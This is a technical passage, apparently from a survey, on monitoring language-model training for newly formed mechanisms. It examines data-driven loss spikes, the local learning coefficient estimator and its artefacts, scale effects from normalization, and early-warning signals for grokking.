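### Spikes tied to particular batches

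Operators of large runs often suspect the data when the loss spikes. The best-known case is PaLM, Google's 540-billion-parameter model of 2022. According to *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2023), the PaLM team avoided each spike by restarting from a checkpoint about 100 steps before it and skipping roughly 200 to 500 batches. When they later fed the skipped batches to the model, it did not spike, so the spike must also have needed a particular state of the weights or the optimizer.

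Repeated text is often suspected of causing loss spikes. In Mellum 2, the developers traced two spikes at the start of training to sequences with little variety, such as a single token filling the whole context. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), on the open OLMo 2 models, reports many long repeated passages in the batches where spikes occurred. But a passage that caused a spike in a large model might not cause one in a smaller model, or after the data was reshuffled. Some passages also appeared in batches without spikes. Excluding long repetitions from the loss removed many, but not all, of the spikes in the gradient norm, the overall size of the gradient. It did not stop the norm from slowly growing, which accompanied more frequent spikes.

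In other tests, the data played a smaller role. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) provoked brief spikes in small models by raising the learning rate. Skipping the triggering batches and restoring the optimizer's earlier state only postponed the next spike. Changing the normalization layers while keeping the seeds fixed substantially reduced the spikes in five matched pairs of runs. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) similarly reports spikes in a family of chemistry models under several shuffling seeds. The developers could not trace these spikes to particular examples, but a much lower learning rate prevented them.

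The training system in *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, skips an update when it detects a loss spike and mixes the same data into later batches. If the spike persists, the system lowers the learning rate. In *K2-V2* (2025), the operators return to an earlier checkpoint only for wide spikes.

These restarts leave some spikes out of the final model's loss curve, so anyone using that curve to estimate how often spikes occur would miss them. *K2-Horizon* (2026) counts spikes on the abandoned branches of its 375-billion-parameter run as well as on the branch that became the final model. Abandoned branches contained 69% of the spike episodes in the first phase of training and 35% in the second. The gradient norm would have given little warning of a spike, since it carried information only in the last ten steps before one.

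### When the data cause a real event

A bump that originates in the data is not necessarily a false alarm, because the data also determine whether and when a mechanism forms. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider trained small models with different batch sizes B (in sequences) and context lengths C (in tokens). They dated the event to the point where the best induction score starts to rise, and fitted

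updates needed ≈ e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

When the batch size doubles, the event occurs after about 77% as many updates but about 55% more tokens. Model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts correlated at 0.986 across settings from about 500 to 2 million tokens per update.

A correlation over such a wide range still allows large errors in a single run. For Pythia's settings, B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, whereas Howe dated the jump in copying to about 2.1 billion. Much of the gap may come from different criteria, because Howe's requires a substantial advantage on repeated text, not just the start of a rise. Anyone using the formula as a baseline for a monitor would have to choose one criterion first.

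The content of the text matters too. Aoyama's team generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of real text and controlled two quantities. The frequency is how often a token A returns after an earlier pair AB, and the reliability is how often B then follows again. Across 60 models, the boundary between forming induction heads and failing to form them lay near

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

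If such returns make up 1% of tokens, B must follow about 89% of the time, but if they make up 10%, about 37% is enough. The total amount of repetition does not determine whether induction heads form. They formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 but not with the values swapped, although the text contained just as many repeated pairs. Repetition alone was also insufficient. In a further experiment where each token was otherwise independent of the one before, by the paper's main measure no induction heads formed, even at the highest repetition rates.

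A change of mixture could therefore move a run across the boundary. Adding code might make repeated pairs more reliable and cause induction heads to start forming, while also lowering the recorded loss at once because code is easier to predict. This is an extrapolation, because the experiments kept the statistics constant throughout each run. Models trained on ordinary text also usually have induction heads long before a late change of mixture. The possibility seems more serious for mechanisms that depend on rarer patterns.

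### Replaying and reshuffling the batches

The check that needs the least compute requires no training. The experimenter freezes a checkpoint from just before the bump and measures its loss on every batch that the run used during the bump. If the frozen network's loss shows the same bump, the text is enough to explain it. This check would identify duplicate pieces of text and the immediate effect of a new mixture.

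If the frozen curve is flat, two further tests help. In a replay, the experimenter trains a different checkpoint on the same batches, perhaps one from several thousand steps earlier or later. In a reshuffle, training restarts from the original checkpoint, with its optimizer averages, and reads the same sequences in a new order over a period several times longer than the bump. The sequences have to stay intact, since repacking the documents would create new ones. Tools such as *TokenSmith* (2025) can extract the batches for a given step. Different causes should produce different results:

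| Cause of the bump | Same batches, different checkpoint | Same checkpoint, reshuffled batches |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual text alone | Bump returns | Bump moves with the text or spreads out |
| Unstable weights or optimizer averages | No bump from a stable checkpoint | Bump stays near the same step |
| Unusual text combined with an unstable state | No bump from a stable checkpoint | Bump moves or disappears |
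| A mechanism forming | No bump if the mechanism already exists | Bump stays near the same step |

Instability and a forming mechanism can give the same pair of results, so the experimenter still has to test for the mechanism directly. The replay should use the same learning rate as the original run, or a difference in learning rate becomes another possible cause.

When a mixture change is planned, it is more useful to fork the run and delay the new mixture on one branch without changing the learning-rate schedule. Any part of the loss drop that is delayed by the same amount is due to the data. If a mechanism also forms later on that branch, the new mixture probably helped cause it, and an alarm at the mixture change could have been a correct warning.

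A single reshuffled run is weak evidence when a spike depends on chance. If half of all orderings produce a spike, one reshuffled run has a 50% chance of avoiding it, while five independent reshuffles have about a 3% chance of all avoiding it.

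## Changes in the local learning coefficient without a new mechanism

Unusual text can bend a loss curve, but it affects the local learning coefficient (LLC) less, because researchers estimate the LLC on frozen checkpoints and can use the same batches of text for each one. However, nobody can calculate the LLC exactly for a typical transformer, so a monitor has to track an estimate, which can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to any mechanism.

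### What the LLC measures

Suppose the weights w* are at a local minimum of the loss, which means that no small change to them lowers it. Let V(t) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss exceeds the loss at w* by less than t. Lowering t shrinks this volume, and the LLC, written λ, describes how fast:

λ = limit of log₂[V(t) / V(t/2)] as t approaches zero.

For small t, V(t) is roughly proportional to t^λ.

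With a single weight w and a loss of w², the values of w whose loss is within t of the minimum form an interval of length 2√t. Halving t divides that length by √2, so λ = ½. With a loss of w⁴, the length is 2t^(1/4), so λ = ¼. A weight that has no effect on the loss contributes nothing to λ. With a loss of 100w², the interval is a tenth as long as with w², but halving t still divides it by √2, so λ is ½. The LLC therefore does not measure how sharply the loss curves.

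If the loss is a quadratic bowl in all d weights, each weight contributes ½ to the LLC, so λ = d/2. Neural networks have lower values because many changes to their weights cancel out or have no effect. The LLC resembles a count of the parameters that matter, so researchers treat it as a measure of complexity.

A formula by Sumio Watanabe, who developed the theory behind the LLC, suggests why a new mechanism might change the LLC. A Bayesian learner with n training examples favours the region of weights where nℓ + λ ln n is smallest, where ℓ is the region's loss and λ is its LLC. Suppose region A has an LLC 10 lower than region B but a loss 0.01 higher. The learner favours A until n reaches about 9,100, then shifts to B over the next few hundred examples, so the loss falls as the LLC rises. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, however. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025) use the formula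 only as an analogy in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, the revised version of their 2024 paper. They also found periods in which the LLC fell, which they say the theory does not yet explain.

### How researchers estimate it

Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced the usual estimator in 2023:

λ̂ = nβ × (E[ℓ(w)] − ℓ(w*)).

E[ℓ(w)] is the average loss of weight settings that a sampler draws from around w*, and nβ is a fixed multiplier. If the region around w* is degenerate, the sampler readily draws other settings with low loss, so the difference between E[ℓ(w)] and the loss at w* is small and the estimate is low.

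The sampler should draw each setting w with probability proportional to

exp(−nβℓ(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

To approximate this, it starts at w* and repeats the update

w_new = w − (ε/2)[nβ∇ℓ(w) + γ(w − w*)] + noise of variance ε.

The gradient ∇ℓ, computed on one batch, pulls the weights towards a lower loss. The γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise pushes them in random directions. This procedure is called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD).

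The researcher has to choose the sampler's settings. If the step size ε is too small, the sampler stops before it has spread out, and if it is too large, the estimate diverges. The multiplier nβ is an inverse temperature, so a higher value confines the sampler to lower losses. The localization strength γ sets how strongly the sampler is held near w*. If γ is too low, the sampler can move to a region where the loss is lower than at w*, and the estimate becomes negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. *You're Measuring Model Complexity Wrong*, an introduction by proponents of the method, acknowledges that the estimate depends on all of these settings, although the true coefficient doesn't. It mainly requires that the estimates rank models correctly by complexity.

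The theory also assumes that w* is a local minimum, which weights in the middle of training usually are not. Hoogland and colleagues call it surprising that the method works far from a minimum, though their estimates were stable throughout training once the tether was strong enough. Wang and colleagues, who applied the estimator to single attention heads, likewise trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

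A single weight shows what can go wrong. Let the loss be ½hw², where h is the curvature, and let the checkpoint lie some way up the side of the bowl, with a loss e above the minimum. Let r = nβh/(nβh + γ), the share of the sampler's total pull that comes from the loss. The distribution is then a bell curve, and averaging the loss over it gives

λ̂ = r/2 − nβe × r(2 − r).

At the minimum, the true LLC is ½, e is zero, and the estimate is r/2, which approaches ½ only when the loss pulls much harder than the tether. With nβ and γ both at 66.7, the settings for one of the two models below, raising the curvature from 1 to 10 raises the estimate from 0.25 to about 0.45, while the true LLC stays the same. Since the curvature at which training remains stable depends on the learning rate, a change in the learning rate schedule could raise the LLC estimate in this way, and the effect would add up over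 thousands of weights.

The remaining term lowers the estimate when the checkpoint is not at the minimum. If the sampler is only weakly tethered to the checkpoint, it moves to the minimum and the estimate drops by about nβe, where e is the checkpoint's loss above the minimum.

### Ten stages in two small models

Hoogland and colleagues estimated the LLC of two transformers throughout training. One was the 3-million-parameter language model in which they tracked induction heads. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contained up to eight pairs (x, y), where x is a list of four numbers and y is a weighted sum of them plus noise. The weighting was new in every prompt, so the model had to infer it from the pairs.

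They divided each run into five stages, LM1 to LM5 for the language model and LR1 to LR5 for the regression model. The last column of the table shows how much the LLC estimate would have risen if the average loss of the sampled weights had stayed constant.

| Stage | Last step | Main change found | Change in loss | Change in LLC | nβ × fall in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 900 | Learns which token follows which | −2.33 | +26.4 | 50.6 |
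| LM2 | 6,500 | Learns common short sequences | −1.22 | +22.5 | 26.5 |
| LM3 | 8,500 | Forms previous-token heads | −0.18 | −1.57 | 3.9 |
| LM4 | 17,000 | Forms induction heads | −0.40 | +8.62 | 8.7 |
| LM5 | 50,000 | None | −0.34 | +1.77 | 7.4 |
| LR1 | 1,000 | Answers about zero for every prompt | −0.32 | +21.4 | 21.3 |
| LR2 | 40,000 | Infers the weighting from the pairs | −2.21 | +149 | 147 |
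| LR3 | 126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs | −0.07 | −12.3 | 4.7 |
| LR4 | 320,000 | Continues to get worse on them | −0.05 | −44.1 | 3.3 |
| LR5 | 500,000 | None | −0.029 | +3.56 | 1.9 |

The last column uses nβ = 21.7 for the language model and 66.7 for the regression model. Hoogland and colleagues give the rule nβ = m/ln m, where m is the sampler's batch size. For the language model, m was 100, which gives 21.7. For the regression model, m was 1,024, which would give 148, but the sampler settings they list give 66.7.

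Eight of the ten stages coincide with a change researchers could identify, which is reasonable evidence that the LLC responds to what a network is learning. But a new mechanism explains only some of those eight stages. Over LR3 and LR4 together, the LLC fell by 56 while the network became less robust and many of its layer-normalization weights shrank towards zero. An alarm triggered by any large change in the LLC would have gone off during that period, although nobody has identified a new computation that formed then.

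In LR5, where Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change, the LLC rises by 3.56, which is less than the sampler's uncertainty. When they repeated the regression estimates with different random noise, the results had a standard deviation of 4.2, averaged over training. They used the same noise at every checkpoint within a curve, so part of the error probably cancels when one checkpoint is subtracted from another. Sharing the noise also makes the curve look smoother than independent estimates would, so its smoothness doesn't show that it is accurate.

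### How the boundaries depend on the analyst

Hoogland and colleagues set their stage boundaries at plateaus in the LLC curve. To find them, they smoothed the curve, measured its slope against the logarithm of the step number, and looked for points where the slope was at or near zero. They list four choices that affect the result: the interval between checkpoints, the amount of smoothing, whether the time axis is logarithmic, and the tolerance for how close to zero the slope must be.

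These choices matter more for some boundaries than for others. At the ends of LM2, LM3, LR2 and LR4, the curve switches between rising and falling, so its slope must pass through zero on either time axis, whatever the tolerance. The other four boundaries separate two rises or two falls, so the slope may come close to zero without reaching it, and whether a boundary exists then depends on the tolerance.

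These boundaries depend on the time axis because the slope of the LLC against the logarithm of time equals its slope per step multiplied by the step number. A rise of one LLC unit per 1,000 steps therefore has a slope of 1 at step 1,000 and 40 at step 40,000. This multiplication also enlarges late fluctuations in the estimates, which can produce extra turning points or hide a plateau.

Results were mostly consistent across seeds. All five regression runs had the same five stages. All five language-model runs had LM1 to LM4, but in three, LM5 split into two further stages. Hoogland and colleagues draw no conclusion from the split, because the estimates are noisy late in training. Someone using the stage boundaries as alarms would have had an extra one in each of those three runs, with no known event to match it. A later study found the "spacing fin" developing during LM5, so these alarms are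 better described as unexplained than as false.

Another unexplained change occurred in a one-layer language model, whose LLC fell between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in its loss. The two-layer model's LLC fell similarly in LM3, before induction heads formed. A one-layer model of this kind cannot form the induction circuit, so a fall in the LLC followed by a loss bump is not specific to induction. Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate the cause of the one-layer model's fall.

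They also compared the LLC with two statistics of the Hessian, the matrix that describes the curvature of the loss in every direction. In the regression model, the largest curvature and the sum of the curvatures revealed only one of the four boundaries, so the LLC estimate is not simply a measure of curvature. The result is weaker evidence that the LLC detects mechanisms better, because the LLC was used to define the boundaries. A fair comparison would need events dated by some other test.

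### The loss inside the estimate

The estimator subtracts the loss at w*, so the LLC estimate rises when that loss falls, unless the sampled loss falls with it. In LR1, the LLC rose by 21.4, and the fall in loss alone predicts 21.3. In LR2 it rose by 149 against a prediction of 147, and in LM4 by 8.62 against 8.7. Over each of these stages as a whole, the change in the LLC is almost exactly the change in the loss, turned upside down and multiplied by nβ. (The match in LR1 and LR2 also suggests that 66.7 is the right multiplier. With 148 the predictions would be 47 and 327.)

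The sampled loss must have stayed nearly constant during these stages while the network improved. The simplest explanation is that the sampler's noise destroyed whatever the network had just learned. In LR2, for example, the network learned to infer the weighting from the pairs, but the weights sampled around it apparently did no better than before. If so, the LLC did respond to the formation of a mechanism, but someone watching the loss would have seen a change of the same relative size without running a sampler.

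The LLC provides more independent information when it departs from the loss. In LR4, the fall in loss alone would have raised the estimate by 3.3, but the estimate dropped by 44.1. The loss at the sampled weights must have moved much closer to the network's own loss, which means the network had become less sensitive to changes in its weights. The departure is smaller in LM5, where the fall in loss alone would have added 7.4 but the estimate rose by only 1.77. The flat curve in that stage is therefore the net result of two larger, opposing changes, which would both be visible if a monitor plotted the sampled loss and the checkpoint's loss separately.

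The same subtraction can produce a false alarm when the learning rate falls. Suppose the optimizer's noise holds a checkpoint partway up the side of a valley, and the sampler slides to the valley floor. In the one-weight example of learning-rate decay, cutting the rate from 0.1 to 0.01 removed an excess loss of about 0.024. If the same amount disappeared here, the LLC estimate would rise by 0.024 × nβ even though the valley had not changed. The rise would be about 3.5 with nβ = 148, nearly the same as the published change in LR5. It would be 1.6 with the regression experiment's value of 66.7, and 0.5 with the language model's 21.7.

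Settling of this kind could have contributed to LR5. The learning rate in that run rose for the first half of training and fell for the second, which includes the whole stage. But the loss dropped by only 0.029 in LR5, and even if settling caused all of that drop, it would explain only 1.9 of the 3.56 rise in the local learning coefficient. Settling cannot explain LM5, because the language model's learning rate was constant, and the effect of settling is far too small to account for LR2 or LR4. It is mainly a problem for a monitor sensitive enough to respond to changes of a few units.

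An operator can reduce the problem by briefly training a copy of each checkpoint at a low learning rate before running the sampler, which would bring each copy closer to its valley floor. The extra training has to be short, or the copies might learn something the original checkpoints had not.

### When the sampler leaves the neighbourhood

An LLC estimate describes the surroundings of a checkpoint only if the sampler stays near it. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) tested this on a much larger model. At the final checkpoint the loss was 1.38 nats, but the weights that the sampler visited had an average loss of 10.56. When the experimenters removed the loss gradient from the updates, leaving almost nothing but random noise, the average was 11.59, so the gradient had barely restrained the sampler. In the study's runs on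 individual components of the model, the predicted random movement was typically about 2.6 times the size of the weights.

With settings like these, the estimate mostly measures how badly the network performs after a large random disturbance. It could still change when a mechanism forms, since the noise would disrupt the new mechanism, but it could equally change because the weights have grown or shrunk relative to the noise. The two small transformers may have had a milder version of the same problem. Hoogland and colleagues' estimates for the language model are on the order of 100, and dividing by 21.7 gives a sampled loss roughly 5 nats above the network's own. The trained network's loss was about 3 nats, so the sampled networks had a loss of around 8, close to the 8.5 that comes from guessing uniformly among the model's 5,000 tokens.

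Even when the sampler stays closer, its error can depend on where it starts. *From Global to Local* (2025) tested several samplers on deep linear networks, which multiply their input by a series of matrices and whose true learning coefficient can be calculated. Ordinary SGLD did well at less degenerate points, but at more degenerate ones its estimates were too low and more variable. Two variants with adaptive step sizes tended to overestimate at the more degenerate points. If training moves a network from a less degenerate region to a more degenerate one, SGLD would therefore exaggerate the fall in the LLC.

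Researchers usually tune the sampler on a few checkpoints and then apply the same settings to the whole run. Hoogland and colleagues searched for settings on the final checkpoint and checked them on some earlier ones, because settings that work at the end of training can fail near the beginning. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026), which uses a similar sampler to study models of granular materials, describes searching until one combination produced healthy sampling at every selected checkpoint, and leaves the robustness of this procedure to future work. A sampler that works at the selected checkpoints might fail between them, and the resulting jump in the estimate would look like a development in the network.

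*Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) recommends estimating the whole curve at several localization scales, because a curve at one scale can include effects of the tether and of the slope at w*. In the one-weight formula, increasing γ lowers r, which changes the contributions of both curvature and excess loss. A jump that persists over a wide range of γ is more likely to reflect the network than one that appears at only one value, which may have come from the tether. Running the sampler for longer doesn't distinguish these cases, since it only makes the estimate at a given scale more stable.

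### A test on toy models of superposition

An unreviewed forum post from 2026 describes a more direct test of whether the LLC changes when no mechanism forms. The test used a toy model of superposition, a small network that has to reconstruct a list of features after compressing them into two hidden units. If most features are absent from any given input, the network can store more than two of them in superposition, meaning that they share directions.

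The event in this test was a jump from about 1.81 to 2.00 in the effective rank of the weight matrix, which measures how many independent directions the matrix uses. Of 20 runs that differed only in their random seed, only about 25% had the expected plateau followed by a jump. When a clean jump occurred, the local learning coefficient was higher at the jump than at random points in the same run.

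The author then varied the sparsity, the chance that a feature is absent from an input. At a sparsity of 0.3, the network stores exactly two features, one for each hidden unit, and never transitions to superposition. The LLC still drifted about three times as much over training as at the standard sparsity of 0.7. The author concludes that LLC drift does not reliably track the formation of circuits.

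That conclusion seems right for drift, but the LLC may still be useful as an alarm. Drift is the total movement of the curve, whereas Hoogland and colleagues place their boundaries at plateaus. A curve can drift a long way without containing a boundary, so the post gives no false-alarm rate for a boundary rule. The network at sparsity 0.3 also has to learn its two features from scratch, so it is a negative run for superposition but not for learning in general.

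The scale of the loss may also explain part of the threefold difference. A feature is present in 70% of inputs at a sparsity of 0.3 and in 30% at a sparsity of 0.7, so errors in reconstructing it contribute about 2.3 times as much to the average loss at the lower sparsity. If the author used the same sampler settings throughout, larger losses and curvatures would give larger estimates, especially with a strong tether. Repeating the comparison with nβ and γ adjusted to the size of the loss would test this.

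The positive result has limits too. Finding that the LLC is high at known jumps does not show how often a high LLC signals a jump. A rate of 25% in 20 runs means about five clean jumps, which is few for estimating how reliably the LLC responds. The LLC also changed when the rank jumped, well after individual features emerged at around step 700. An alarm based on it would have come too late to warn of the features, even in the runs where it correctly registered the jump.

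Studies of grokking also give mixed results. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) reports that LLC curves track the onset of generalization. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), a network learned addition modulo 53. Its LLC rose early and then declined smoothly, while the estimated number of features the network used dropped sharply when it generalized. The two quantities still had a correlation of 0.908. The studies used different networks, so they don't contradict each other, but the second shows that the LLC can closely follow the general course of training without changing distinctly at generalization.

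### Estimates for single heads

Hoogland and colleagues, who are proponents of the LLC, expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the arrival of in-context learning, to produce separate stages in the LLC of a whole network. Wang and colleagues developed the refined LLC for smaller changes. To estimate it for one attention head, the sampler changes only that head's weights. Researchers can also replace the training text with another kind, such as code, to measure how much a component matters for that kind of text.

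Wang and colleagues applied this method to all 16 heads of the two-layer language model. When they grouped the heads by the shape of their curves, the groups matched the functions they had separately determined for the heads. Induction heads had curves similar to one another, as did heads that memorize common token sequences. Two induction heads had nearly identical values on ordinary text at the end of training, but one had a much higher value on code. Wang and colleagues expected this head to specialize in patterns common in code, and when they removed it, the model's predictions that worsened most did involve more punctuation and special characters.

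The refined LLC also led the researchers to the bracket-matching circuit that the first study of this model had missed. They measured each head's refined LLC on text predictions from a one-layer model, which can capture only simple sequences. During the third stage, the values began to fall for first-layer heads that memorize sequences but rose for second-layer heads. The second-layer values also began to fall in the last stage, but less steeply. This contrast suggested that the first-layer heads were shifting from simple sequences to something that required both layers, and the removal tests supported that hypothesis.

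This is the best evidence that a change in the LLC can reveal a mechanism nobody was looking for. However, Wang and colleagues interpreted the LLC after training, when they had the complete curves and could choose which comparisons to pursue. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that most LLC results are retrospective in the same way and that nobody has yet shown that a transition can be predicted before it happens.

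## Signals that move because a scale changed

An LLC estimate can rise because the loss surface around a checkpoint has become more sharply curved, even when the true coefficient is the same. Many networks contain weights that can be rescaled without changing the output for any input, and this rescaling can change the curvature. A monitor that tracks curvature, gradient size or weight size can therefore raise an alarm when the function the network computes has not changed.

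### Weights whose size has no effect

Normalization layers make this possible. Such a layer takes a list of numbers inside the network, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. If all the weights just before the layer double, the numbers double and so does their standard deviation, so the division cancels the change. For any positive constant α,

L(αw) = L(w).

Weights are scale-invariant if multiplying them by any α > 0 leaves the loss unchanged, so that L(αw) = L(w). Differentiating both sides with respect to w gives α∇L(αw) = ∇L(w), so multiplying the weights by α divides the gradient by α. Differentiating again shows that the same scaling divides the curvature by α². Halving the weights therefore doubles the gradient and quadruples the Hessian trace, which is the sum of the curvatures along the coordinate axes, while the loss stays the same.

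The loss b²/(a² + b²) is a two-weight example of this effect, since it depends only on the direction of the point (a, b). At (r, 0) the loss has its minimum, zero, and its curvature in the b direction is 2/r². When r shrinks from 1 to 0.5, the curvature rises from 2 to 8. With nβ and γ both at 66.7, the one-weight formula for the LLC estimate then rises from about 0.33 to 0.44, although the true coefficient remains ½.

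The size of the weights does affect how fast the network learns. Let g̃ be the gradient at the point that has the same direction as w and length 1. At w itself, the gradient has size ‖g̃‖/‖w‖, so one step of gradient descent moves the weights by η‖g̃‖/‖w‖. Dividing by ‖w‖ gives the change in direction, which is all that affects the output:

change in direction ≈ (η/‖w‖²) × ‖g̃‖.

The quantity η/‖w‖² is the effective learning rate. Adam already divides out the size of the gradient, so under Adam the direction of w changes roughly in proportion to η/‖w‖. In both cases, a growing norm acts like a learning-rate decay that isn't in the schedule and could produce the same kind of drop in the loss.

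When weights are exactly scale-invariant, a monitor can track ‖w‖ × gradient size and ‖w‖² × curvature, which don't change when the weights are rescaled. The norm itself can look like a good signal in ordinary runs. In Howe's grokking experiments, it gave early warnings in such runs, but its median lead time fell to zero when interventions held the norm fixed.

### A cycle in the training loss

Since rescaling the weights leaves the loss unchanged, the loss has no slope along w, and the gradient is always perpendicular to the weights. By Pythagoras' theorem, every gradient step then makes the weights longer, adding η²‖g̃‖²/‖w‖² to their squared length. Weight decay of strength k shortens them, removing about 2ηk‖w‖² from the squared length at each step. The two effects balance when

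η/‖w‖² = √(2ηk) / ‖g̃‖.

As the network fits its training data, ‖g̃‖ shrinks, and the balance moves towards a higher effective learning rate.

Some earlier researchers expected the weight norm to settle at an equilibrium, while others expected training to become unstable. In *On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization*, Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues (2021) found that training can go through both conditions repeatedly. They modified small image classifiers so that every trainable weight was scale-invariant, then trained them for 1,000 passes through the data at a constant learning rate.

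At the start of a cycle the loss is high, and large gradients increase the weight norm, which lowers the effective learning rate. Once the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the gradients become small and weight decay shrinks the norm, so the effective rate rises. Eventually a few very large steps move the network out of the low-loss region. The gradients become large again and quickly increase the norm, which lowers the effective rate, and the network relearns the task.

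The learning rate and weight decay determine how long this takes. At values of 0.01 and 0.001, the effective learning rate doubles about every 35,000 steps, or roughly every 89 passes through the data, once the gradients are negligible. In one run with these values, training destabilized at around pass 200.

To test the explanation, Lobacheva and colleagues rescaled the weights to a fixed norm after every step, and the cycle disappeared. When they started doing this at pass 150 of that same run, the loss did not destabilize. When they waited until pass 180, it rose only once. They also report the cycle in ordinary networks with some weights that are not scale-invariant, and with momentum, Adam and other kinds of normalization.

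A rule that fires on a steep fall in the loss would go off in every cycle. The falls do reflect learning, because the network had lost its accuracy, but it is regaining an ability it had before. If the monitor is meant to detect the first formation of a mechanism, every alarm after the first cycle would be false. The shrinking norm would be a reasonable warning of the instability, but its recovery would come too late, because the loss starts to rise before the norm does.

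### Evidence from transformers

Most current transformers are only approximately scale-invariant. Each layer adds its output to a running sum, and the normalization layers act on that sum, so shrinking one layer's weights reduces that layer's share of the sum and changes the result. The same tendency may still be present in a weaker form.

Li, Zhou and Xu (2026), in *Weight-norm Criticality*, derive the norm at which it should cause trouble. If scale-invariant weights would have curvature ρ at norm 1, they have curvature ρ/c² at norm c. That curvature passes the stability limit of 2/η when the norm falls below

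c* = √(ηρ/2).

For loss spikes, Li and colleagues compute the boundary from the curvature along the gradient instead of the largest curvature. In small normalized networks, spikes lined up with periods in which a layer's norm stayed below this boundary. However, they first filtered out brief crossings, reasoning that these need not cause a spike. An operator watching the norm would see those crossings too, so the match does not give a false-alarm rate.

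Li and colleagues also trained a transformer with 187 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, with weight decay of 0, 0.5 and 1. Spikes became more frequent as the decay increased, and in further tests this trend held for five ways of arranging the normalization layers. Weight decays of 0.5 and 1 are strong, since many language models use about 0.1. Li and colleagues also don't report the regular cycle that Lobacheva's team saw.

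Exempting the feed-forward layers from weight decay reduced the number of spikes and lowered the loss. This shows that strong decay harmed those layers, but it may have done so for reasons other than a change in scale. Better evidence for a scale effect comes from small image classifiers, where stronger decay produced spikes in networks with normalization but not in the same networks without it.

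### Layer-normalization collapse

Normalization layers usually multiply each of their outputs by a trainable weight. In the small regression model for which Hoogland and colleagues tracked the LLC, a large fraction of these weights in the final normalization layer went to zero during stages LR3 and LR4. Many weights in the unembedding, which turns the hidden state into a prediction, collapsed at the same time. The model's prediction came to depend on only a handful of hidden dimensions. During LR4 the collapse spread to earlier normalization layers, particularly the one before the first attention block.

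Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the collapse explains part of the 56-unit fall in the LLC estimate over these two stages, because the output stopped responding to changes in many of the weights.

This could be an artefact of how the network is parametrized. Let a be the normalization weight for one hidden dimension and b the unembedding weight that multiplies it. Only their product ab affects the output. Suppose the dimension is useless and its contribution adds (ab)² to the loss. The settings (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) compute the same function, and the true LLC is ½ at both. But with nβ and γ both set to 66.7, the estimated LLC is about 0.33 at (0, 1) and only about 0.015 at (0, 0), where the sampler has to move both weights away from zero before the loss rises. If a reaches zero first and b then drifts to zero, the estimate falls by about 0.32 while the network's behaviour stays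 the same. A fall of 56 would take roughly 180 such pairs, though the real weights will have different curvatures.

The evidence that the model really became simpler is that its outputs changed, whereas a pure reparametrization would leave them the same on every input. The model kept improving on typical prompts but got worse at learning from prompts with unusually large inputs. The dimensions it stopped using may have helped it with those inputs. The timing alone can't establish this, because the model could have specialized in typical inputs while a separate, harmless collapse lowered the LLC.

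One could test this on a checkpoint from the end of LR4 by finding the hidden dimensions whose unembedding weights are practically zero, setting those weights to exactly zero, and resetting each dimension's normalization weight to 1. The output should barely change. If the LLC estimate regains most of the 56 units it lost, the fall was mainly due to parametrization. I expect parametrization to explain only part of the fall.

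If the simplification was at least partly real, an LLC alarm during these stages could have been useful even without a new mechanism. Someone who investigated the alarm might have discovered the drop in robustness, which did not show up in the loss on typical prompts.

### The commutator defect

A signal for grokking, the late jump from memorization to generalization, has a dependence on scale built into its definition. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, calls it the commutator defect, and it measures how much the result of two gradient steps depends on their order. From a checkpoint θ, take one step on batch A and then one on batch B to reach θ_AB. Start again from θ and take them in the opposite order to reach θ_BA. With g_A and g_B the gradients at θ, the defect is

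D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ × ‖ηg_B‖).

Here η is a step size of 0.001 used only for the measurement. Where the gradient is constant nearby, the order makes no difference and D is zero.

Xu tested the signal on two tasks. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings of parentheses outputs the nesting depth at each position. An alarm goes off when the median of five measurements exceeds both 20 and ten times the baseline, which is the median of the first three measurement points. The event it should warn of is test accuracy of at least 98% at three consecutive evaluations.

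On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs grokked, and the alarm came first in 11 of them. The other, at a learning rate of 0.001, grokked at step 2,500 without setting off the alarm. This was a missed detection, although the paper's headline count is 11 out of 11. On the Dyck task, 15 of 16 runs grokked. According to the text, the alarm came first in 14 of them, but in the list of individual runs it came first in all 15.

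A companion paper on arithmetic modulo 97 suggests why the SCAN alarm did not go off. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) found that the defect peaked at around 10,000 at the lowest learning rate but only at about 20 to 60 at the highest, where a threshold of 20 leaves little margin. Four arithmetic operations grokked at all six learning rates with three seeds each, which should make 72 runs, but the lead-time analysis includes only the 43 with a detectable onset. If the total is 72, about 40% of the grokking runs gave no usable warning, and misses were far more common than the SCAN result suggests.

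The lead times also depend on how Xu dates the event. For three SCAN runs at a learning rate of 0.0001, the average lead is 5,767 steps if the event is sustained 98% accuracy and 2,033 steps if it is the first time accuracy reaches 95%. The same change in definition shortens the average lead for three Dyck runs from 4,733 steps to 800. Much of the apparent lead time therefore came after the networks had learned most of the task.

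### A fixed step number does as well

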